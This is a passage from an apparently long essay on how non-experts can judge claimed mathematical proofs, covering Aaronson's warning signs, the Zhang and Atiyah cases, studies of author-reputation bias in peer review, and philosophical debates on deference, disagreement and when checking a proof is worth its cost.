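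To show that laypeople could use the checklist, Anderson applied it to climate change, using only the first few results of a web search and the pages they linked to. She soon found a survey of scientific papers in which 75% accepted that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position and none disagreed. But Anderson is a professional philosopher who knew what to look for, so her search does not show how well ordinary readers would do.

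Anderson herself cites less encouraging evidence about the public, from surveys that show a gap between American opinion and the scientific consensus. She thinks people can judge experts but often aren't inclined to, and she blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values. Other philosophers object that people who already hold the wrong opinion need the criteria most and are the least likely to apply them correctly.

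### Cognitive islands

Anderson's checklist relies on signs that outsiders can read. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, considers fields without such signs, where only an expert can recognise an expert. A field is a "cognitive island" if it has no test of expertise that outsiders can understand and no link to another field that has one. Car repair is not an island, because the owner can see whether the car starts. Particle physics may have no such test of its own, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works.

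Nguyen thinks morality and art are the most likely islands. Number theory meets at least the first condition, since Nguyen can't tell a good number theory proof from "mechanically generated garbage".

Nguyen argues that most people have some ability to recognise moral experts and still have some need for their advice. This is a reply to the philosopher Michael Cholbi, who had argued that expert moral advice is useless because anyone who can recognise the experts doesn't need it. If a colleague keeps raising arguments that you resist at first and later accept, you have reason to think the colleague is a better judge than you are. A mathematician from a neighbouring field could assess a specialist this way, but a complete beginner could not.

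People who judge experts by their own partial expertise run a different risk. They will choose good advisers and improve if their judgment is sound, but if it is flawed, they will choose advisers who share the flaw and become more confident when those advisers agree with them. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber", and it can trap people who are honest and careful. The two sides of a dispute may also be unable to agree on a panel of experts to settle it, since each will think the people who agree with them understand the subject best.

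### Tests from outside

A test that doesn't rely on the experts' own judgment can help an outsider choose between them, but only if bad experts would probably fail it. Precise predictions are good tests, because nobody is likely to guess the date and place of an eclipse by luck. Working devices are good tests of the theories they depend on, but may not test the disputed part. For example, a digital signature scheme can sign and verify every message correctly and still be insecure, as HAWK was.

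Machine-checked proofs have given mathematics a test of this kind. Someone who can't follow any number theory can still find out whether several proof-checking kernels accepted a proof, though they must trust a specialist about what the formal statement means. These proofs could also provide better track records, because once a theorem is settled, earlier opinions about it can be checked. The records would be lopsided, however, because a successful formalization shows that the believers were right, but a failed one rarely proves that they were wrong. A specialist who believed every claimed theorem could therefore have an excellent record.

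Acceptance by neighboring fields is useful evidence because their members usually have different training and are less likely to share a specialist's blind spots. But they may have taken the result on trust, and they can use a false theorem for decades without running into trouble, as knot theorists did with Little's. An outsider can learn more by asking them whether they have checked the result, or whether something in their own work would have gone wrong if it were false.

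Many outside tests support a whole field without favouring either side of a dispute within it. Planes rarely crash, which Nguyen considers a good reason to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give each other. If two licensed engineers disagree about a new wing, though, a passenger can't use the safety of existing planes to decide which of them is right, so someone has to build the wing and test it.

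## How much do reputation and other outward signs tell?

Most people form an opinion of a new proof from things they can see without following the argument. They look at the author's record and institution, and at the journal that accepted the paper. They may also notice whether the writing is clear and explains how to get past the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts, how the author answers objections, and whether other specialists have begun to use the result. Experts rely on such signs too, because nobody has time to read every claimed solution to a famous problem.

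### Aaronson's ten signs

In January 2008 several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a paper claiming a fast method for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. He hadn't read it because it didn't seem plausible enough. Three commenters on his blog said the paper looked good. Then László Babai, who had set everything else aside to study it, found a flaw, and the author withdrew the claim.

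The episode led Aaronson to ask, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, how to decide within ten minutes whether such a paper is worth reading. He accepted that the author's identity matters, but because of the danger of elitism he used only signs visible in the text.

Several of his warning signs concern presentation. The paper isn't written in TeX, the typesetting system that nearly all mathematicians use. It spends pages on material every reader already knows, or dwells on the philosophical importance of its theorem. The opening promises a proof, but by the end the method only "seems to work". Other bad signs are that the paper rests on a misunderstanding of the question, ignores earlier work, or goes straight into technical details without presenting a new idea.

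The most reliable signs are those specialists look for when they want to refute a proof quickly: the argument would also prove something false, or it conflicts with a known impossibility theorem. Aaronson once spent four months proving such a theorem and later used it to reject a paper or two without reading them. A correct proof can't show either sign, so a reader who is sure of one can stop reading. But it usually takes a specialist to recognise these signs. An outsider can only check whether the author discusses these problems.

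Aaronson's tenth sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He thought it was the hardest sign to apply, but often the decisive one. He compared it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you are more likely in Chinatown. Many capable people have already tried the standard tools on any famous problem, so a solution that needs nothing else would probably have been found by now. It is still possible that everyone overlooked it.

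Some true results fail these tests. Aaronson named David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who wrote breakthrough papers on quantum computing without TeX, and a commenter added the topologist Clifford Taubes. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found the first fast test for prime numbers that needs neither random choices nor an unproved hypothesis. One commenter thought their paper failed three of Aaronson's tests, including the one about weak techniques, and another noted that most of it uses only algebra from a first graduate course. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had tried it earlier. If readers can disagree about whether a paper passes a test even after they know the result is true, an outsider can't expect much from that test.

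Levent Alpöge's two results from 2026 would also have done badly if judged by outward signs, since one was in a poorly written paper and the other had no paper.

### Zhang and Atiyah

On 17 April 2013 the *Annals of Mathematics* received a paper by Yitang Zhang, a lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire. After his doctorate in 1991 he had struggled to find an academic job and had worked as an accountant and in a sandwich shop. He claimed to have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The twin primes conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but nobody had previously proved such a result for any fixed limit, however large.

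Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013) reports that the editors fast-tracked Zhang's paper because it was extremely clear and showed full command of recent work. He had a favourable referee's report within three weeks.

Zhang had also identified the exact obstacle he was trying to overcome. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had come "within a hair's breadth" of the result. Their method depends on a number called the level of distribution, which measures how quickly the primes start to show certain regularities. Mathematicians knew it was at least 1/2, but the method needed it to be higher, by any amount. Three other experts had earlier reached 4/7 by adjusting the definition, but nobody could make the adjusted definition fit the method. Zhang changed the method's filter, or "sieve", so that it used only numbers without large prime factors.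 The new sieve filtered slightly less well but was flexible enough to make the argument work.

Zhang would still have failed some of the tests. He used existing methods, and the number theorist Andrew Granville said all the experts had failed with the same approach, so a sceptic could have called his techniques too weak. One of Aaronson's commenters distrusts any such paper that doesn't thank one or two well-chosen experts for reading a draft. But according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang’s Spectacular Mathematical Journey*, Zhang knew nobody who understood the work well enough to check it, so he spent two months rechecking it himself.

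Michael Atiyah, who won a Fields Medal in 1966 and shared the Abel Prize in 2004, had about as strong a record as a mathematician can have. In September 2018, at 89, he claimed in a lecture in Heidelberg to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His write-up was five pages long. The American Mathematical Society's *On Michael Atiyah and the Riemann Hypothesis* (2018) points out that the official description of the problem takes 11. Atiyah cited three works: a paper he had not yet published, which contained much of the theory, one of his lectures, and a 1966 book. Cook (2018), in *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function*, wrote that people would immediately have dismissed anyone else with a simple proof as a crank.

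Many experts doubted Atiyah too. The day before the lecture, the mathematician John Baez bet that the proof would not convince them, because of Atiyah's recent work. In 2017 Atiyah had shown experts a 12-page proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups, which usually takes 255 pages, and they had not responded. In 2016 he had posted a solution to the famous geometry problem of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Baez described the solution as "full of big holes". Atiyah's answer was the opposite of Alpöge's.

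Experts never accepted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis has turned out to be true, but that isn't evidence that his argument was correct, since most number theorists already expected it to be true.

A reader who covered up the names would probably have judged both papers correctly. Zhang's was detailed and built on the best earlier work, whereas Atiyah's was very short and cited almost nothing. Baez's prediction also suggests that, when the name is visible, how the author's recent claims of a similar kind have fared matters most, and prizes for work done decades earlier are a weaker guide. People retell these two stories because reputation was so misleading in them, so the stories can't show how often it misleads. Nobody knows how many correct papers by unknown authors have gone unread.

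Aaronson worried that if he was too strict, people would remember him for ignoring a genius, and if he was too lenient, he would spend his life proofreading cranks' work. Dismissing a correct proof is harder for other people to put right than trusting a wrong one. Someone may find the error in a trusted proof when they try to use it, but nobody has a reason to look again at a proof that readers have dismissed.

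It makes sense to set a lower bar for reading a paper than for believing it. Suppose one in 200 claimed solutions is right, and screening by outward signs lets through 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Someone who screens 200 papers this way will have about 21 left to read. Each has only about a 4% chance of being right, and one in five correct papers goes unread.

### One paper, two names

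Many experts could judge Atiyah's five-page argument, and his fame didn't get it accepted. But a famous name seems to have a large effect on reviews of ordinary papers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a finance paper that two members of the team had written together. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 people to review the paper and received 534 reports. Each reviewer saw Smith, Inoua or nobody named as the corresponding author, and could not find the paper online.

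For the main comparison, the invitation gave no name, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. The results were:

| Name on the paper | Reports | "Reject" | "Accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also raised the ratings on specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions, although the data were the same.

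Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation itself. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the name was Smith's and 28.5% when it was Inoua's. Those who agreed to read Inoua's paper judged it less harshly than reviewers who saw his name only later, and they did not rate it significantly worse than the anonymous version was rated.

A laureate's record may be evidence of quality, but the editor already knows who the author is and asks for a report to learn something more. If the reviewer's verdict depends on the name, an outsider who counts both the name and the favourable report counts the name twice. The experiment used one paper and two authors far apart in reputation, so the effect is probably smaller for most papers.

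Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a similar trial at an orthopaedics journal. They invented a paper about communication and safety during surgery, put five subtle errors in it, and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (HealthDay, 2016). Of 119 reviewers, 62 saw the names and 57 did not. *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not.

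In Okike's trial, as in the BMJ trial of the 1990s, hiding the authors' names made no difference to how many errors reviewers found. Okike says in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that reviewers caught fewer than one of the five errors on average. So famous names may make reviewers more forgiving without making them less careful, although the errors were so subtle that the trial could easily have missed a difference. Okike notes that randomised studies from 1998 had found no bias from showing names. His trial had no version with unknown authors, so it can't show whether an obscure name would have hurt the paper.

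Observational evidence supports this. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Papers by newcomers to a conference were less common where referees could see who the authors were, after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. But those conferences may also differ from the others in ways the study didn't allow for.

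Names affect mathematicians too, but perhaps only when an argument leaves them unsure. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos showed people an informal argument by Timothy Gowers that a million sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal digits of π, because the digits seem to behave like random ones. In the first experiment, 180 mathematicians rated how persuasive it was. The average was 46 out of 100 among those who knew it was by Gowers and 36 among those who did not. In two further experiments with other mathematicians, the gap was about 12 points each time. A full proof by George Pólya, who is about as famous, scored 78.7 both with and without his name.

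Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that an author's authority matters only when a reader has finished the argument and still has doubts. One participant reasoned that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence against his own conclusion. If Inglis and Mejia-Ramos are right, reputation should have the most influence on how people judge very long or difficult proofs, because few readers can resolve all their doubts about them. The researchers did not test this, and an experiment would be hard to run with a proof that takes months to read.

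### A strong record and a quiet year

An outsider who has nothing else to go on should still use these signs, but it helps to put numbers on them. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose one in 200 claimed solutions to famous problems has been correct, so that the starting odds are 1 to 199. The author has a strong record, and such records are 20 times as common among people whose claims were right as among people whose claims were wrong. A year has also passed without anyone finding an error. If a correct proof would always survive the year and a wrong one would survive it 20% of the time, this has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. The new odds are

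(1/199) × 20 × 5 = 100/199,

a probability of about 33%.

But the quiet year may partly repeat the evidence from the author's record, because readers who trust the author may check less carefully. If they would miss an error half the time, the quiet year multiplies the odds by only 1/0.5, or 2. The odds fall to 40/199 and the probability to about 17%. If nobody read the paper during the year, the silence isn't evidence at all, and the probability from the record alone is about 9%.

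As with HAWK, how much a period without a reported error tells us depends on who has been looking. One of Aaronson's commenters suggested waiting a week or two with any well-publicised claim, because if it lasts that long "it's more likely to be wrong in a more interesting way". Even after several experts had verified Zhang's proof with high confidence, Goldston wrote in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes* that he still expected a "probationary period" of a few months. Because so many number theorists were eager to read the proof, those months without a reported error were much stronger evidence than years without one would be for a paper that nobody reads.

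### When authors aim at the signs

A sign is useful only while wrong papers show it less often than correct ones, and authors can change that once they know what readers look for. Aaronson estimated that checking whether a paper used TeX was enough to catch at least 60% of wrong claims of a breakthrough. If nearly all correct papers used TeX and at most 40% of wrong ones did, using it had a likelihood ratio of at least about 2.5. On the first day of comments, a reader who described himself as half outside academia told other outsiders that LaTeX, the usual version of TeX, was free and "a first step". If every author followed his advice, the ratio would drop to 1.

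AI has made good prose almost as easy to produce as good typesetting. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million papers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified probable AI use from the words in the abstracts, and measured how complex the writing was by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI use, more complex writing went with a higher chance of appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among those with such signs it went with a lower chance. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

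People who started using AI also posted more papers, about 36% more on arXiv and 60% more on a social science site. Readers therefore have more papers to screen just as one of their shortcuts stops working.

These findings are based on models much weaker than today's, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the reversal. Their method misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, so it may mostly have caught careless users. AI-written text is also not a reliable warning sign. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics. The shares are almost certainly higher now, and some of the best recent mathematics is AI-written.

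Length used to be at least a sign of effort. A person who writes 940 pages, as Masullo did, has evidently worked hard, even if the proof is incomplete. An AI system can produce thousands of pages without anyone working hard, and many of those pages may be unnecessary. Alpöge's code ran to 17 million lines, but it turned out that only about 76,000 were needed.

Studies of online job markets suggest what happens when writing stops being informative. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and employers began to rely more on work histories. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a model of such a market to estimate that if written applications no longer indicated ability,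 the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cover letters are very different from proofs, but Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to react in a similar way, by relying more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would partly undo a benefit of AI, which has made writing in English less of a disadvantage for researchers who aren't native speakers. It would also make things harder for unknown authors, as Zhang was. His clear writing helped get his paper read within weeks, but a chatbot can now give almost any paper the same polish.

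Other signs are harder to fake, though they take longer to read. A chatbot can easily write a page about known obstacles, so the page is weak evidence, but it lets a specialist go straight to the step where the author claims to overcome them. Fluent replies to critics are also easy to produce. A short reply that persuades a critic to withdraw an objection is much better evidence than a long one that doesn't, such as Mochizuki's.

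The hardest sign to fake is that other specialists build on the result, because an error in it could undermine their own work. Even this can fail, as it did with Little's theorem about knots. A result is most secure when someone also reaches it in another way. Within about a year of Zhang's paper, James Maynard used a much more elementary method to prove its main result, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The result would then have stood even if Zhang's argument had contained an undiscovered error.

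## When should one defer, and when check for oneself?

An outsider who has found a trustworthy specialist can accept the specialist's verdict on a proof outright, weigh it against their own doubts, or spend time and money checking the proof.

### Letting an expert's belief replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a very strong form of deference. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) summarises her argument, which begins with trust in oneself. Nobody can show that their senses, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them. She thinks the most rational response is to trust them anyway, because people do this naturally and anything else leaves the mind in conflict with itself. Other people have similar faculties, so to be consistent one must give some weight to their beliefs too, and more when they have been careful.

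Some people are better than you at finding the truth about a subject. Such a person is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to be right by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. The authority's belief then "replaces my other reasons", as Zagzebski puts it, rather than just adding to them. She calls this *preemption* and extends it to communities and to moral and religious teachers.

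She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may know they are in a hurry, but they don't weigh that against the law.

In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, Baril doubts the inference from trusting oneself to trusting others. If someone offers you a cupcake for trusting yourself, you have a reason to trust yourself but no reason to trust someone else, however similar their faculties are to yours. Avoiding inner conflict may be a reward of the same kind. This is a good objection to Zagzebski's argument, but a non-expert doesn't need that argument to justify trusting number theorists about a proof, because there is ordinary evidence that they are better than other people at judging number theory.

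Raz's own argument is about track records. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, an outsider is right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 42, and the expert is right about 36 of those. An outsider who always follows the expert gets 90 right, while one who keeps their own answer in a random third of the disagreements gets 80.

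Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats learn to pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People pick green about 75% of the time and are right only about 63% of the time.

### Cult leaders, pills and double counting

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that preemption would make it rational to obey a cult leader. Someone who grew up in a cult may conscientiously judge that its leader knows best, because the cult taught them the beliefs they use to judge. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, points out that a cult leader is not an authority if the word applies only to people who are in fact better informed. But he admits that this doesn't help followers who have picked the wrong person.

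Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient could reach this conclusion only by weighing the advice against what they already know about pills, which preemption is supposed to rule out. She also thinks the track-record argument supports a different rule, which is to follow the expert except when their claim is highly doubtful. In the example with 100 questions, an outsider who overrules the expert only on two obvious mistakes gets 92 right.

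Lackey would treat experts as advisers, like expert witnesses whose testimony a jury weighs with the other evidence. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. She imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a passing remark from a competent colleague. Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but she can't explain or defend it, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't state it as an expert. A number theorist who vouches for a proof because a friend has read it is in the same position.

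Weighing one's own evidence against an expert's verdict can also go wrong, because the expert may have already considered that evidence. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* describes a pupil who learns of Einstein's discovery that two events need not be either simultaneous or not. Everyday experience leads her to think otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and took it into account. If she weighs hers against his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from a judgment she considers better than her own.

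Grundmann limits this argument to cases where the outsider has no reason to think that the expert lacks some of the outsider's evidence, that the expert has gone outside the subject, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Even then, the expert's verdict replaces only the outsider's reasons from within the subject, so the outsider can still reject a claim because it contradicts itself or other experts dispute it. Jäger replies that people in a thoroughly isolated community may have no such evidence.

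Jäger also doubts that experts have usually considered everything an outsider knows. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, although the instructor had probably never heard his reasons.

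For a long proof, Grundmann seems mostly right about the mathematics. An outsider's feeling that a step looks odd adds almost nothing to the verdict of a specialist who has worked through it. Lackey is right about evidence outside the mathematics, such as whether the specialist read the whole proof or has a stake in it. The specialist's verdict does not already take this evidence into account, so the outsider should weigh it.

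A claim that sounds absurd may still be true. Grundmann asks how far a rope tied tightly around the equator would stand off the ground, on average, if someone made it 12 metres longer. People tend to answer close to zero, but the distance is about 1.9 metres. Someone who remembers that a circle's circumference is 2π times its radius doesn't need to defer or to trust their intuition, since the extra rope increases the radius by 12/(2π) metres, or about 1.9 metres, whatever the size of the earth.

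### Huemer's case against thinking for oneself

Checks are rarely that easy, and Michael Huemer argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) that ordinary people who investigate public controversies for themselves usually do worse than people who don't. He compares three strategies: "credulity" (adopting the belief of most experts), "skepticism" (giving up on the question), and "critical thinking" (assessing the arguments while giving no weight to the fact that an expert accepts them). If you can use only one of two instruments, and one is 80% accurate and the other 60%, you should use the first. Huemer thinks this holds even when the second instrument is your own mind.

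If you investigate a claim the experts agree on and reach their conclusion, your belief is no more accurate than if you had deferred to them. If you reach a different conclusion, you are probably wrong, and if you can't decide, you have probably missed a truth you could have had by deferring. If the experts disagree despite their advantages, you are unlikely to settle the matter, so you should suspend judgment.

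Huemer also imagines a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a long-running dispute about ethics and picked a side. Few professors would adopt the student's view just because he holds it. If his method isn't reliable enough for them to accept his conclusion, it is hard to see why he should accept it himself.

One could compromise by considering both the experts' opinions and one's own reading of the evidence. Huemer grants that this would help an ideal reasoner, but he expects real people to give their own impressions too much weight. The outsider who dropped from 90 right answers to 80 made this mistake.

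Huemer's argument for deferring to experts is strong when many experts have studied a question. It is much weaker for a new proof that hardly anyone has read, because there may be no expert judgment to defer to. Huemer makes an exception for cases in which the experts haven't seriously tried to assess the arguments. This is common with long proofs. An outsider who notices it has a reason to withhold belief, but noticing it doesn't help them judge whether the proof is correct.

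Another difficulty is that most philosophers recommend critical thinking, so a reader who defers to them would have to reject Huemer's thesis. Huemer's answer still requires some people to check for themselves, because he says he is addressing the experts, who must first evaluate his argument on its merits.

Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies that reasonable credulity already requires critical thinking. This is plausible, since someone has to work out who the experts are and what most of them believe. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability. Vaidya values it for its role in forming a "critical identity", which a person can't get by copying correct answers.

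Checking can also bring understanding. Jäger observes that good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, not to discard those reasons and adopt the teacher's view. A mathematician who hopes to extend a theorem may gain more from understanding it than from being a few percentage points more confident that it is true.

Readers who never check also leave themselves open to fraud. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds this problem to her earlier case against deference. An expert who means to exploit people benefits if they have set aside their own reasons for suspicion. The chance of a check can deter such experts. If an author gains 10 from publishing a result they know to be false and loses 100 if someone exposes it, they can expect a net loss once the chance of exposure passes 10%. Readers don't have to check everything to deter fraud, but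 if they all take Huemer's advice, the chance of exposure is zero. These benefits are good reasons for a community to have some checkers, but they don't mean that each outsider should be one.

### When equals disagree

Two specialists who have read the same proof and disagree about it face a different problem, since neither is an outsider. In the standard example, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. He regards disagreement as good news, because it gives people a chance to correct their mistakes.

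Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the term "equal weight view" for the view that you should give an equally good adviser's opinion as much weight as your own. If you could favour your own answer instead, you could go through a long list of disagreements with that adviser, assume that the adviser made most of the mistakes, and reach the absurd conclusion that you are the better judge without having checked anything. Critics reply that on the equal weight view we would have to suspend judgment about almost everything interesting, because some clever friend always disagrees. Elga denies this in the published version, *Reflection and disagreement* (2007).

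Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 30% likely, and one person says 30% while an equally able colleague says 90%. If they split the difference, both end up at 60%, even though the first person judged the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks that what they should believe depends on both the evidence and their disagreement.

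Kelly is right that a good argument doesn't become worse because someone misreads it. But the colleague who said 90% also thinks they are following the evidence, so Kelly's advice is hard to use while the dispute lasts. Mathematicians can usually look at the disputed step together, which is better than splitting the difference or standing firm. Until then, lowering one's confidence seems sensible.

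Sometimes a specialist claims an insight that they can't put into words. Peter van Inwagen has argued that such private evidence can justify holding on to a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Feldman answered with an example in which two people with equally good eyesight look at the same lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, but both should still become less sure. The same goes for two readers of a proof if one "just sees" that a step works and the other doesn't.

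In practice it is hard to know who counts as an equal. King's *Disagreement* (2012) is subtitled "A Good Peer Is Hard to Find". The friends at the restaurant have settled many bills and checked them with a calculator, so they can compare track records. If only three people have read a proof, they may never have judged the same argument before, and one may know the methods better while another has less at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exact equality matters little, just as with weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you have to treat them as equally heavy.

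People shouldn't use the disagreement itself to decide who is the better judge. Defenders of the equal weight view require a reason independent of the dispute for trusting one person less, for example that a friend has had too much wine. Mochizuki came close to breaking this rule when he inferred his critics' "profound ignorance" largely from what they had written about his proof. A critic who concludes that Mochizuki must be confused because he won't concede the point makes the same mistake.

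Some beliefs are secure enough to keep even when an equal disagrees. If one of the friends had said that each share of a €242 bill was €450, the other could have dismissed the answer without redoing the sum, because no share can be larger than the bill. Likewise, if several proof-checking programs have accepted a theorem and its statement is easy to read, a colleague who still thinks it false has probably made a mistake, however able they are.

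### Alexander and Yudkowsky

Outsiders can also go wrong by being too easily persuaded. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other crackpots and found them just as convincing, although their theories contradicted one another.

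Alexander decided to stop evaluating such arguments and accept what professors of archaeology believe. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his belief. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He also admits in the reposted essay that people who never learn this helplessness are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

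Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argued in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* that outsiders can sometimes know better than the experts in charge, depending on the incentives. Nobody should expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. But an institution can persist in an error if the people who see it can't fix it or gain nothing by doing so. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. He got this view from economists outside the bank, so he was partly choosing between experts.

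Alexander's advice and Yudkowsky's are compatible, because the first is about how well an outsider can judge arguments and the second is about how well a field corrects itself. Whoever found a fatal error in a famous, widely read proof would become well known, so an outsider who thinks they have found one is almost certainly mistaken. But if nobody is paid or praised for reading a 500-page paper, an outsider can reasonably suspect that it contains errors nobody has noticed, though suspecting this does not make them able to find one.

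### Is a check worth its price?

Whether to check also depends on what is at stake. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a published algorithm is correct. Building a product on it will earn 20 if the algorithm is correct and lose 100 if it isn't, in thousands of dollars. A check costs 5. If it catches 60% of errors, it saves on average

0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6,

which is more than it costs. If it catches only 30%, roughly the share of planted errors that the BMJ's reviewers found, it saves 3 and is not worth doing. With these figures, a check has to catch more than half of all errors.

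So far the check has never condemned a correct algorithm. Suppose it does so 10% of the time, and the engineer then gives up the product and the 20 it would have earned. False alarms cost

0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8

on average. This reduces the value of the better check from 6 to 4.2, so it is no longer worth 5.

The engineer can, however, ask a specialist about the suspicious step before giving up. The check will raise an alarm 15% of the time, and 60% of those alarms will be false. If asking costs 4 and always shows whether the alarm is false, it adds an average of only 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. The check and the question together then cost an average of 5.6 and save 6.

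Higher stakes can justify even a poor check. If the engineer were 90% sure and could lose 1,000, a check that catches 30% of errors would save 30 on average. If the engineer were 99% sure and could lose only 100, a check that catches 60% would save 0.6. So someone who mentions a theorem in a lecture can defer, while someone about to spend three years extending it probably shouldn't. A check is also worthless if its result wouldn't change what anyone does.

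A check is more valuable when people share its result. If ten engineers each face the original decision, a check that costs 5 and catches 30% of errors saves each of them only 3, so none would pay for it alone, but it saves them 30 in total.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can easily make some checks without following the whole argument, such as testing a consequence of the claim. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. Testing the first dozen values by hand would not disprove the claim that it always does, but a computer would quickly find the first exception at *n* = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. It helps to test cases where a false claim would be most likely to fail.

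Asking the author or a critic about the disputed step can also be useful, even to someone who can't judge the answer. Specialists who have done the work can usually say where the difficulty lies and what would go wrong without a certain assumption, while people passing on someone else's verdict can't. If two specialists disagree, an outsider can ask each to state the other's objection and see whether the other accepts the wording.

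An outsider can often find out who has checked which part of a proof. "Experts have checked the proof" may mean that five people read the introduction and nobody read the appendix. For years mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups although one part depended on an unfinished manuscript. An outsider who knew no group theory would have discovered this by asking who had read the final version of each part. The answers also show which parts to pay a specialist to check, since a first reading of an unchecked chapter is worth more than a seventh reading of another.

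If a proof is written in Lean, an outsider with some programming skill can rerun the check by downloading the code, building it in a sandbox, listing the axioms and running a second kernel. An ordinary computer can do this in hours for the 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The outsider then doesn't have to trust anyone's report that the code passed, and needs a specialist only to read the formal statement and its definitions.
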